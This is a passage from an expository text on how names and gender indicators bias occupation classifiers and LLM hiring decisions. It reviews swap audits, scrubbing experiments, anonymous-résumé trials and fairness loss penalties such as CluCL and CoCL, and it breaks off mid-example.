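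These percentages do not isolate the effect of names, because each altered biography had both its first name removed and its pronouns switched to the other gender. No biography received a different name, so the results also do not show how predictions change when a name suggests another ethnicity or age.

Most predictions stayed the same, but the indicators may still have affected the scores behind them. In a classifier that adds up word weights, a given swap changes the difference between two occupations' scores by the same amount whatever else the biography contains. Suppose that a swap raises the score for nurse by 1 relative to surgeon, and that no other occupation is plausible. If the probability of nurse was 50 per cent, it rises to 73 per cent. If it was 1 per cent because the text was clearly about a surgeon, it rises only to 2.7 per cent. The predicted occupation therefore changes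 mainly when the rest of the biography leaves it unclear.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at people whom the word-based classifier labelled correctly only after the swap. The table lists the most common confusions. Each percentage is the share of these people in an occupation who had received that wrong label before the swap.

| Women's occupation | Label before the swap | Share | Men's occupation | Label before the swap | Share |
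|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapper | Model | 14.7% | Paralegal | Attorney | 7.1% |
| Pastor | Teacher | 8.5% | Interior designer | Architect | 4.7% |
| Software engineer | Professor | 6.5% | Dietitian | Professor | 4.3% |
| Surgeon | Professor | 4.8% | Interior designer | Photographer | 3.5% |
| Surgeon | Physician | 3.8% | Yoga teacher | Teacher | 3.3% |

The mistakes follow familiar stereotypes, and several would matter in a search for candidates. But some of the percentages are based on very few people. The test set has only about 35 female rappers, so 14.7 per cent of those affected is at most about five women.

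### Which groups language models favour

Most recent swap tests ask language models to judge job applicants rather than identify their occupations. The results conflict, even about which groups benefit.

Gao and colleagues created pairs of fictitious candidates, differing only in first and last names, for 6,007 real entry-level vacancies. They asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It invited only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443, a net gap of 2.12 percentage points (510 / 24,024) in favour of White names.

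None of the 13 later models had a significant gap in that direction. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of these gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the name changed that model's answer for 15 per cent of the pairs, about five times the net gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

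Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Their data include only one model from 2023, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested the explanation more directly by comparing ten recent open models before and after post-training. They had each model choose between two job candidates and varied one candidate's name and graduation year. The models tended to choose Black, female and younger applicants. Post-training shifted their choices towards Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 points on average, but the shift for race came almost entirely from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Post-training may therefore explain the reversal in some models, but evidently not in all.

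Earlier audits also differed on which names were favoured. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises one in which names associated with Black women led to the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which Black and female candidates had an advantage of up to 12 points in interview rates when prompts included realistic details about the employer.

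The findings conflict partly because researchers ask different questions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) combined 120 résumés with common male and female names and asked several older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, about hiring and pay. Across all their tests, the models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet most of them offered the woman less money.

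Gerszberg and colleagues also tested gender-neutral names followed by pronouns, such as "(she/her)". For the smallest Llama model and for Mistral, the gender difference in pay was about twice as large as with gendered names. Pronouns can have a stronger effect than names, which is another reason not to attribute the changes on Bias in Bios to names alone.

### One candidate in twelve versions

Keita and colleagues published a much more detailed audit in November 2026. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public dataset and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White). The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and some gendered wording. For example, one candidate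 appeared as "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", in one version and as "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead", in another.

The audit used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Each model evaluated all 29,808 versions in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior human resources expert trained in fairness. In each role, it estimated a salary under three instructions, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The audit required 1,490,400 requests in total.

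When the models were instructed to consider the entire profile, the male version had the higher average salary with every model in both roles. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or from 0.98 to 2.82 per cent of the women's average. It appeared in all six groups, but these results are not independent because each group used the same gendered wording. Assigning the role of a fairness-trained expert changed the gap only slightly and did not always reduce it.

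Telling the models to use only the name widened the gap in eight of the ten model-role combinations. The models still received the whole text, so this doesn't measure what they would predict from a name alone. Keita and colleagues treat it as a stress test because the instruction itself may increase a model's reliance on the name.

The main gaps combine the effects of the wording with those of the "identity header", which consists of the name, title and pronouns. To separate them, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés in White and Black versions and created new combinations, such as a male header with the wording from the female version. Let S(h, w) be the estimated salary with header h and wording w, each of which is male (m) or female (f). The effect of the header is

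H = ½[S(m, f) − S(f, f)] + ½[S(m, m) − S(f, m)],

which averages the difference between headers over the two kinds of wording. The effect of the wording is

W = ½[S(f, m) − S(f, f)] + ½[S(m, m) − S(m, f)].

H and W add up to the whole gap between the original male and female versions, S(m, m) − S(f, f). The table gives both effects as percentages of the women's average salary. GPT-3.5 is missing because OpenAI had retired it.

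| Model | Role | Header | Wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41* | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19* | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | 0.45* | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama | Senior expert | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
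| Mistral | Senior expert | 0.47* | 2.85 | 3.32 |

*Not statistically significant.

The male wording raised the salary in all eight cases, and the male header raised it significantly in four, where it accounted for 32 to 59 per cent of the gap. An employer who removed names, titles and pronouns from these résumés would therefore leave a large part of the gap in place. The share due to the name alone is unknown, because everything in the header always changed together. Some of the wording could also be relevant to pay, since "technical lead" sounds like a job as well as a stereotype.

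The lists of suitable jobs come closest to occupation classification, and they showed a much smaller effect. The first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 points more often for men, which may only reflect managerial phrases in the male wording. The lists for the male and female versions of a résumé shared few titles, probably by chance. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini, lists for men and women overlapped as much as two answers to an identical prompt did.

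Differences between the six groups varied from model to model and are hard to interpret, partly because the affiliation clauses described different activities as well as different backgrounds. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group from the full profile, the models identified White versions as White in only 8 per cent of answers. In most of the rest, they said they could not tell.

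### Small averages and unstable decisions

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable demographic effect. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changed only the applicants' names, and fixed their main test before collecting the data. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after a correction for multiple testing. Without the correction, 36 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce almost two false positives on average even if names had no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in the data and recovered them in proportion to their size, so a failure of the method is unlikely to explain the result.

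In the same audit, appearing first on a list helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference. Order mattered even more in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse. They gave small models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which of two first names fitted best. Depending on the model, the name listed first was between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to be chosen as the name listed second. Apart from this order effect, all five models in the results tended to choose female names and common names, four tended to choose names from the 1980s over names from the 2010s, and three tended to choose White names.

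These preferences show what the models associate with names when given almost no other information. They are weak evidence of how the models would treat a full biography, which also describes the person's work. The sizes of the preferences are less certain than their directions, because the paper is inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma it tested.

Changing only the name can greatly change an individual's score even when the average effect is near zero. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models score résumés for 14 jobs in India under surnames associated with different castes. They found no significant overall difference in scores between surnames from the constitutionally protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But GPT-OSS-120B gave one software résumé, which lacked two required qualifications, 55 points out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar"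 and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Roy and colleagues picked out such examples afterwards, and some went the other way, so they are not evidence of bias against a caste.

The researchers also tested first names associated with five ethnic groups, using American name data for most of the groups. Nemotron 3 Ultra produced 29 significant differences between groups of names, while the other three models produced none. A name can therefore affect one model's predictions without detectably affecting another's.

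In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied this instability in nearly a million summaries of résumés. They had four models summarise the same résumé under eight names, and ran every prompt twice to measure random variation. Changing the name altered the words of the summary slightly more than repeating the prompt did. The factual content stayed largely stable, and most of the variation was in the final sentence, which assessed how well the candidate suited the job. When another model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, the differences made some decisions unstable without consistently favouring any group. An audit that measures only gaps between groups would miss this instability, even though it means the name affects who gets the job.

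### From a changed output to discrimination

If an output changes more than random variation would explain, the program must be using the name. But it isn't necessarily responding to gender or race, since Keita and colleagues cite evidence that American names also signal education, income and citizenship. If people associate Lakisha with poverty as well as with being Black, replacing Lakisha with Emily changes both associations. Age can interfere in the same way, as the preference for names from the 1980s suggests.

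To limit this problem, Bone and colleagues used a list with 500 names per group. They argue that any other association could explain their results only if it held across a diverse set of names. This reduces the effect of oddities such as a name shared with a celebrity. It works less well for class, because if distinctively Black names tend to be associated with lower incomes, a longer list of them will be too.

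The distinction between race and class matters for the remedy, because an engineer who equalises outcomes for Black and White names may leave the prejudice against poorer people untouched. An applicant may not care much about it, since losing an interview because her name sounds poor is no fairer than losing it because her name sounds Black, and neither association is evidence of how well she would do the job.

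Some name effects have nothing to do with social groups. Keita and colleagues cite a 2023 study by An and Rudinger in which results depended on the number of tokens in a name. Bhetwal and colleagues found no such relation, but they used only the 500 most popular names for each sex and decade, which probably include few that a model splits into many tokens. The prompt can also matter. In a 2024 study of hiring emails, also cited by Keita and colleagues, acceptance rates varied across 820 prompt templates. An audit that uses one prompt may therefore reflect that prompt more than the model.

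A swap can also unintentionally change the meaning of the text. When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the pronouns in a biography, a sentence such as "She lives with her husband" would have become "He lives with his husband", because "husband" was not on their list. The new biography describes a gay man, not a male counterpart of the original woman. Changing only the name would create a different problem, because a man's name such as Neil would appear with the pronoun "she". Few texts in the classifier's training data have this mismatch, and its prediction may change for that reason.

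A classifier can still be unfair if swapping the name doesn't change its prediction, because the swap leaves every other difference between men's and women's biographies in place. In the experiment on wording by Keita and colleagues, for example, male wording raised the salary even when the name, title and pronouns stayed the same.

### Swapping names in the training data

Engineers can also use swaps to train a classifier that depends less on names. In counterfactual data augmentation, they add a copy of the training texts in which words such as "he" and "she" are swapped. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, proposed two changes to this method. First, they replaced texts instead of adding them, because the added copy doubles the amount of text and fills it with near-duplicates. In their version, called counterfactual data substitution, each document has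 a one-in-two chance of being replaced by its swapped version. Second, they swapped first names as well, pairing each female name with a male name that is about as common and about as strongly gendered.

Suppose that a share p of the people in an occupation have female names. After the coin tosses, the expected share is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p was. Before substitution, a female name in Bias in Bios is strong evidence for nurse over surgeon. Afterwards, about half the biographies in each occupation have female names, and a classifier that treats Nancy and Neil differently no longer gains anything by it.

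The method removes only the differences within each pair of names. If Nancy is paired with Neil and Latisha with Tyrone, the classifier can still learn to treat Nancy and Neil differently from Latisha and Tyrone. Removing ethnic associations would also require swapping names between ethnic groups, and removing age associations would require swapping names between generations.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested their method on word embeddings, not on occupation classifiers. They found that it made words with stereotypical associations cluster less strongly by gender, which swapping gendered words but not names had not done. This is relevant to classifiers that take embeddings as input, but it doesn't show how much the method would narrow a TPR gap.

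Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained a language model on human-rewritten examples to change the gender, race or age of people mentioned in a text. Unlike a fixed list of word pairs, such a model can take context into account. Garg and colleagues had earlier added a penalty to the loss whenever a text and its swapped version received different scores. This trains the classifier directly to score both versions the same, whereas substitution only removes the statistical reason for treating the names differently.

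An employer who uses another company's language model usually cannot retrain it. The employer can easily instruct the model to be fair, but such instructions did not consistently help in the audit by Gerszberg and colleagues. Karvonen and Marks found that simple anti-bias prompts failed once they added realistic context, and they edited the model's internal activations instead.

Substitution also leaves proxies such as "softball" in place, so a classifier can still learn some of what it used to learn from the name.

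## Deleting names and pronouns from the text

The simplest way to stop a name from affecting a classifier's prediction is to delete it from the text before classification. Deletion needs no demographic labels or special training, and it guarantees that swapping one name for another won't change the prediction. Researchers have tested it on the Bias in Bios dataset, where they also deleted pronouns and titles. Economists have run comparable tests on human recruiters by removing names from job applications.

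### The argument for deletion

The argument for deleting names is that it prevents discrimination and loses no useful information. This follows if a person's name is irrelevant to their job, the name reveals which groups they belong to, and a classifier without access to the name cannot use group membership.

There is good evidence that names reveal group membership, and it is reasonable to assume that they are irrelevant to occupation in most biographies, apart from those of famous people. But a classifier can act on group membership without the name, by using any other word that carries the same information. If a biography says that a surgeon "lives with her husband", deleting "her" still leaves "husband".

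De-Arteaga and colleagues set out what would have to be true for deletion to work. Let X̃ be a biography without its explicit gender indicators, G the person's gender and Y the person's occupation. Scrubbing removes all information about gender within an occupation if

P(X̃ = x | G = woman, Y = c) = P(X̃ = x | G = man, Y = c)

for every text x and every occupation c. In other words, any given scrubbed text must be as common among female surgeons as among male ones. A classifier that reads only X̃ would then recognise the same share of both, and every TPR gap would be zero apart from chance. It would also be impossible to tell female surgeons from male ones by reading their scrubbed biographies.

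If a program can guess gender among people with the same occupation, the condition is false and the scrubbed text still contains information about gender. That doesn't prove that an occupation classifier uses the information, so the TPR gaps need measuring too.

### Scrubbing the biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each subject's first name and eleven other words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". In the Nancy Lee example, "Nancy has years of experience" became "has years of experience". They kept surnames, which indicate little about gender but a good deal about ethnicity, and words for relatives, such as "wife" and "mother".

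They then trained their three kinds of classifier on the scrubbed biographies and compared them with the originals. Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the TPR gaps shrank, although some occupations still had very large ones. Romanov and colleagues found that scrubbing reduced the RMS gap for gender from 17.3 to 11.1 points. The gaps also continued to follow the gender balance of each occupation, as the correlations between women's share of an occupation and their TPR gap show:

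| Classifier | Correlation with gender indicators | Correlation after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (which words appear) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in gaps that a linear relationship with the occupations' gender balance accounts for. It doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so halving every gap would leave it unchanged. For the bag-of-words classifier, scrubbing lowered this share from 72 to 55 per cent, so more than half of the variation in gaps still went with the gender balance. Women in mostly male occupations still tended to have lower true positive rates than the men, and the classifier would still compound the imbalance, though more slowly.

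The stable accuracy is good news for an employer who worries that making a classifier fairer will make it less accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues present it as a case with little trade-off between the two, and they note that other research had found examples where removing a sensitive attribute made a system less fair. But accuracy may have held steady either because the gender indicators were of little use or, much less reassuringly, because the classifiers replaced them with other words that signal gender.

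### Guessing gender from a scrubbed biography

To find out how much information about gender was left, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender instead of occupation. They couldn't simply use all the biographies, because nine in ten nurses in the dataset are women. A classifier could predict "woman" from words about nursing without detecting any difference between the biographies of male and female nurses.

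They therefore kept only the occupations with at least 1,000 biographies of each gender in the training data. From each of these 21 occupations, they drew 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men at random, for a total of 42,000. They balanced the test data in the same way. A classifier given only the occupation would then guess the gender correctly half the time. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5 per cent of the time and the neural network 68.2 per cent.

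These figures are well short of certainty, but they show that a classifier can still act on gender after names and pronouns are deleted. When there are equal numbers of women and men, the share of women a program labels "woman" minus the share of men it labels "woman" equals twice its accuracy minus one. For the neural network this is 2 × 0.682 − 1 = 0.364. An employer who rejected everyone the network labeled "woman" would therefore reject women at a rate 36 percentage points higher than the rate for men.

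No employer is likely to do this openly, and an occupation classifier isn't instructed to either. It will use the difference only as far as that lowers its loss. The two percentages are minimum estimates, because a more capable program might detect differences that these two missed. They don't cover the seven occupations, such as rapper, that had too few women or too few men.

Some of the remaining differences may come from how men and women describe themselves, and others from their specialties within an occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention both explanations but do not separate them.

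### Substitutes for the deleted words

The neural network's attention mechanism made it possible to look for the substitutes directly. For each word in a biography, the network computes a number that depends on the word and its surroundings, then turns these numbers into weights with the softmax function. It predicts from the weighted sum of its internal representations of the words, so a word with a large weight contributes more to the prediction.

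De-Arteaga and colleagues first applied this to the network that predicted gender from scrubbed biographies. They added up each word's weights over all the test biographies. Whenever they repeated the training, the same five words ranked highest, in the order "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

These words were only candidates, since a word that reveals gender does not necessarily affect occupation predictions. The team therefore compared two occupation classifiers, one trained on the original biographies and one on the scrubbed ones. The word "women" had larger weights for every occupation in the classifier trained on scrubbed text, and the other candidates behaved similarly. Without the pronouns, the network seems to have relied on the next best evidence of gender.

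Part of the increase is arithmetic. The weights in a biography add up to one, so if "she" had 10 per cent, deleting it would raise the weights of all the other words by about 11 per cent even if nothing else changed. The shift was smaller for "husband" and "wife" than for "women", which suggests that arithmetic is not the whole explanation. A comparison with neutral words such as "university" would have been a better test. Attention weights also don't show which occupation a word makes more likely. "Women" had some weight even in occupations with little or no TPR gap, and De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that using information about gender does not always produce a gap.

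Their strangest result came from testing the classifier trained without the word "she" on biographies with the pronouns left in. It gave "she" much more weight than the classifier whose training data contained the word thousands of times.

They suggest this happened because both classifiers received words as embeddings, in which "she" resembles "woman" and "mother". A network that has learned to respond to embeddings like that of "woman" will also respond to "she", even if "she" was not in its training data. Because the network had learned to use weaker hints of gender, it gave a great deal of attention to an unmistakable one. A bag-of-words classifier would not behave like this, since it has no weight for a word that was not in its training data.

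Engineers therefore have to make the same deletions in the training data and in any text the classifier processes later, and they have to be thorough. A missed nickname or misspelt title could affect a classifier trained on scrubbed text more than one trained on ordinary text.

### Deleting more words

If a classifier relies on "husband" and "mother" once "she" is deleted, the obvious response is to delete them too. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) automates this. It finds the words that matter most to a classifier's predictions, uses a language model to identify which of them refer to a protected attribute, and removes those words from the training data so that the engineer can retrain the classifier. It covers the nine characteristics in Britain's Equality Act 2010, which include age, disability, race and religion as well as sex.

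To find the important words, the system estimates how much each word contributed to each prediction, adds up a word's scores over all the texts, and divides by the number of times it occurs. Without the division, rare but influential words would never reach the top of the list. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then classifies the top words one by one.

In a test on a toxic-comment classifier, GPT-3.5 Turbo marked 93 of the 400 most important words as referring to protected attributes, while a list of 51 terms from earlier research matched only nine. Two human experts marked 72 and 66. The model marked "headscarf" as a reference to religion, for example, which a list of explicit labels would probably miss.

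Greco and colleagues then applied the system to biographies from Bias in Bios, with first names already removed. They used BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of the five most frequent occupations. The professor classifier did not rely on words about gender, so they report results for the other four. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and rises when a classifier finds more of the people in an occupation or wrongly includes fewer people from other occupations.

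| Occupation | Protected words in the top 400, before | After | Of these, new | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 43 | 27 | 9 | 0.939 | 0.930 |
| Attorney | 18 | 8 | 5 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Journalist | 32 | 18 | 6 | 0.886 | 0.887 |
| Physician | 24 | 16 | 13 | 0.936 | 0.939 |

The number of protected words fell by 43 per cent on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the team deleted only words about gender, their number fell by 79 per cent on average, and from eleven to two in the nurse classifier.

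However, 33 of the 69 protected words that remained were not among the original ones and had become important only after the others were deleted. Something similar happened with a classifier of opinions about an Indian election. Of the 200 words that mattered most to its negative classifications, 16 referred to protected attributes before the deletion and 16 did afterwards, 14 of them new. Because the top of a ranking has a fixed number of places, some words will move up when others are deleted, even if the classifier relies on them no more than before. Even so, a single round of deletion clearly leaves protected words among those that matter most.

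The other 36 protected words are puzzling for a different reason, because the system had marked them for removal from the training data. BERT had probably learned their meaning from its pretraining text, just as the earlier network got information about "she" from its embeddings.

A more basic limitation is that Greco and colleagues define fairness as not using protected attributes explicitly, and measure it by counting words. They did not measure TPR gaps for these classifiers, so we can't tell from their results whether the classifier that relied on fewer such words also recognised more of the male nurses.

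Wider deletion has drawbacks besides lower accuracy. The system ignores context, so it treats "black" the same way in a sentence about a person and in one about a desk. When the team repeated the labelling with example sentences, the results overlapped by only 75 per cent. Wider deletion also takes time. Explaining one prediction took about 0.2 seconds on a single graphics processor, so the 98,344 test biographies would take about five and a half hours for each classifier. The slower of the two methods that the team compared needs 30 seconds per prediction, or 34 days in total. The engineer must then train every classifier a second time.

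Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, did measure the gaps between women's and men's TPRs, also using BERT on Bias in Bios. Deleting pronouns left other words that revealed gender, so they searched BERT's embeddings for the words most similar to "he" and "she", kept those that were common in the biographies, and checked by hand that they were related to gender. They deleted the top 75 and retrained the classifier. The gap shrank in every occupation.

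They also tried leaving the text unchanged and discarding biographies of the more common gender in each occupation until women and men were equally represented. This barely changed the gaps. Nurses in the balanced data were no longer mostly women, but the sentences about female and male nurses differed as much as before. Baksi and colleagues suggest that this is why balancing the numbers was not enough.

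Deleting 75 words may therefore achieve much more than deleting 11. The effect on accuracy is unclear, since the study concentrates on the gaps. Some of the deletions must remove relevant information. For example, a physician who specialises in women's health needs the word "women" to say so.

De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word in their vocabulary by its frequency and its correlation with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible. Those words include "surgery", and deleting it would leave a classifier unable to recognise surgeons of either gender.

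### Anonymous applications read by people

Employers hid applicants' identities from human judges long before anyone removed names and pronouns from text for a classifier. In the 1970s and 1980s, American symphony orchestras introduced screens at auditions so that the jury could not see who was playing. *Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) cites a study by Goldin and Rouse in which these screens raised a female musician's likelihood of being selected by 25 to 40 per cent. The study used records of past auditions rather than a randomised experiment, so the effects of other changes in the same period are harder to rule out.

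De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the screen that hides musicians from the jury in orchestra auditions. The jury can still hear a woman's shoes as she walks to her chair, so orchestras commonly lay a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. Similarly, words like "husband" can still suggest a person's gender in a scrubbed biography.

Job applications are more like biographies than auditions are, and studies of removing names from them have had mixed results. The most surprising results come from France. A 2006 law required firms with more than fifty employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the rules needed to put it into effect. In 2009 it decided to try a voluntary scheme first. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a randomised experiment that evaluated this scheme.

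*Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the three economists belong, describes the experiment's design. The French public employment service invited firms to take part if they had more than fifty employees and had asked it to screen applicants. Of these, 1,005 firms (62 per cent) accepted. For each vacancy, an agent chose applicants with suitable skills, and the firm was randomly assigned to receive their résumés either in the usual form or without the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The team followed 1,268 applicants for 598 vacancies and counted as minority candidates those who were immigrants, were the children of immigrants or lived in deprived neighbourhoods.

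Minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview with ordinary résumés, and 13 points less likely with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. The number of interviews per vacancy did not change, so the interviews minority candidates lost went to other candidates. According to The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a news report on the early results, a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from one in eight to one in six.

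Two things probably explain this. Firms could choose whether to take part, and those that did were already more willing to interview minority candidates than those that refused, so anonymity kept them from acting on that willingness. Names and addresses also helped them interpret the rest of the résumé. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* explains that minority applicants more often had gaps in their employment records, which firms well disposed towards them tended to overlook when they could see the name.

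This casts doubt on the premise that a name is irrelevant to the job. A name is no evidence of skill, but it can change what other evidence means. If employers discriminate against people from certain neighbourhoods, a year without work is weaker evidence about a person's ability if that person lives there. A recruiter can allow for this only if they know the address. Similarly, a classifier that sees no names or pronouns must treat a phrase the same way whoever the biography describes.

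The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of this experiment. That may have been hasty, because a compulsory scheme would also have covered the firms that refused, where anonymity had the best chance of helping.

In Australia, Hiscox and colleagues tested more than 2,100 public servants from 14 government agencies. Each participant read 16 fictitious résumés for a senior post and shortlisted five. One group saw numbers in place of names. The other two saw the same résumés with names, and each résumé that had a woman's name in one group had a man's in the other, such as Wendy Richards and Gary Richards.

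The officials favoured women and minorities. Compared with a résumé that had a number instead of a name, one with a woman's name was 2.9 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, and one with a man's name was 3.2 per cent less likely. These are relative changes. Five of the 16 candidates made each shortlist, so the average chance was 31 per cent, and a 2.9 per cent increase adds just under one percentage point. The largest effect was for the one candidate whose résumé identified her as an Indigenous woman, who was 22.2 per cent more likely to be shortlisted. The 9.4 per cent increase for an Indigenous man was not statistically significant.

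The averages hid considerable variation. Human resources staff were 41.4 per cent more likely to choose minority women when they could see who the candidates were, while some agencies showed no significant preference. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that nobody would be hired as a result, so they may have been more generous than usual. Hiscox and colleagues got the same results after excluding the few participants who might have guessed the study's purpose, but they acknowledge that only a trial with real vacancies could settle the question.

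By contrast, SBS's *"Blind recruitment" trial leads to more female employees* reports that another Australian agency, the Bureau of Statistics, hired more women when it hid some of the applicants' details for 19 senior positions. Women had held only 21 per cent of its most senior posts. But there was no comparison group, so the increase could be due to who applied rather than how the panel judged them.

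Evidence from Finland makes that plausible. The City of Helsinki made hiring anonymous for some job titles and not for others, and *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* compares the two. When the city announced that hiring would be anonymous, more people applied, and the additional applicants were mainly women. Anonymity also increased the hiring of people with foreign names. It did not change how long new employees stayed or what they earned, so there is no sign that the city hired less suitable people. As in France, the managers who chose anonymous hiring when it was optional differed from the rest.

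Hiding a name removes whatever effect the name had, so it helps a group that recruiters were marking down and hurts a group that they were favouring. This is why the same measure could work in Helsinki and backfire in France. The same applies to language models that screen applicants. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names, while most of the later models favoured Black names. Removing names would have helped Black applicants with GPT-3.5 Turbo but got them fewer interviews with several of the later models.

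In *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, updated in 2025, the economist Ulf Rinne reviews experiments in seven countries, including Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, and comes to a similar view. He concludes that anonymity can prevent discrimination at the first stage of selection, but only where there is a lot of it, and that it can obstruct an employer's other efforts to increase diversity. He also warns that anonymity may only postpone discrimination, because recruiters learn who the candidates are when they meet them. A search tool that deletes names and pronouns from biographies has the same weakness, since the recruiter who receives its list of surgeons will see their names.

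## Penalising correlation with names during training

Scrubbing removes some of the words that reveal gender, but a classifier can still lower its loss by relying on the others. Romanov and colleagues changed the loss so that training favours classifiers that do equally well for people with different kinds of names. Their method uses names only during training. It needs no gender or race labels, because name embeddings contain information about both.

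### Names in the loss

In ordinary training, the program adjusts its weights to lower the average cross-entropy. Romanov and colleagues add a second term:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty.

The penalty is large if the classifier does better for some kinds of names than for others. The engineer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller penalty. If λ is zero, training is ordinary. The penalty is used only during training, which produces a normal set of weights that a recruiter can apply to biographies without names.

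A classifier trained with this penalty still processes names in unscrubbed biographies like any other words. The penalty discourages a large weight on "Nancy", but the prediction may still change if someone replaces "Nancy" with "Neil".

The penalty comes in two versions, Cluster Constrained Loss (CluCL) and Covariance Constrained Loss (CoCL). Both use two quantities for each person i in the training data: nᵢ, the average of the embeddings of the person's first and last names, and pᵢ, the probability that the classifier gives to the person's true occupation.

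CluCL starts by sorting the names into k clusters with k-means. For each occupation c and each cluster u, it computes m(c, u), the average of pᵢ over the people in that occupation whose names belong to that cluster. It then takes the difference between every two clusters and squares it:

penalty for c = [1 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ [m(c, u) − m(c, v)]².

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of clusters u and v, of which there are k(k − 1), so the result is the mean squared difference between clusters. The full penalty is the average over all occupations.

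CoCL needs no clusters. It computes the covariance between pᵢ and nᵢ within each occupation:

covariance for c = average of (pᵢ − p̄) × (nᵢ − n̄),

where p̄ and n̄ are the averages for that occupation. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they have no linear relationship. Because nᵢ is a list of numbers, the covariance is a list of the same length. CoCL takes the length of this list as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squares) and averages it over all occupations.

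CluCL can reduce only differences between its clusters. If the clusters separate names by gender alone, it does not address race. With more clusters, it can cover combinations such as Black women, but each cluster contains fewer people from each occupation. CoCL uses every coordinate of the embedding, so it does not require choosing a number of clusters.

Both penalties, CluCL and CoCL, compare people only within the same occupation. Suppose a classifier gives every nurse a probability of 0.9 for the correct occupation and every surgeon 0.7, whatever their names. In a pool of 1,000 nurses and 1,000 surgeons with the gender shares of Bias in Bios, the average would be 0.87 for women and 0.72 for men, only because most of the nurses are women. CluCL and CoCL would both be zero, since the classifier treats women and men in the same occupation alike, but a penalty computed over the whole pool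 would penalise the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose that name embeddings have a single coordinate, which is −1 for men's names and +1 for women's. Two male surgeons have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and two female surgeons have 0.6 and 0.4. The average probability is 0.65 and the average coordinate is zero, so the covariance is

[(0.25 × −1) + (0.05 × −1) + (−0.05 × 1) + (−0.25 × 1)] / 4 = −0.15.

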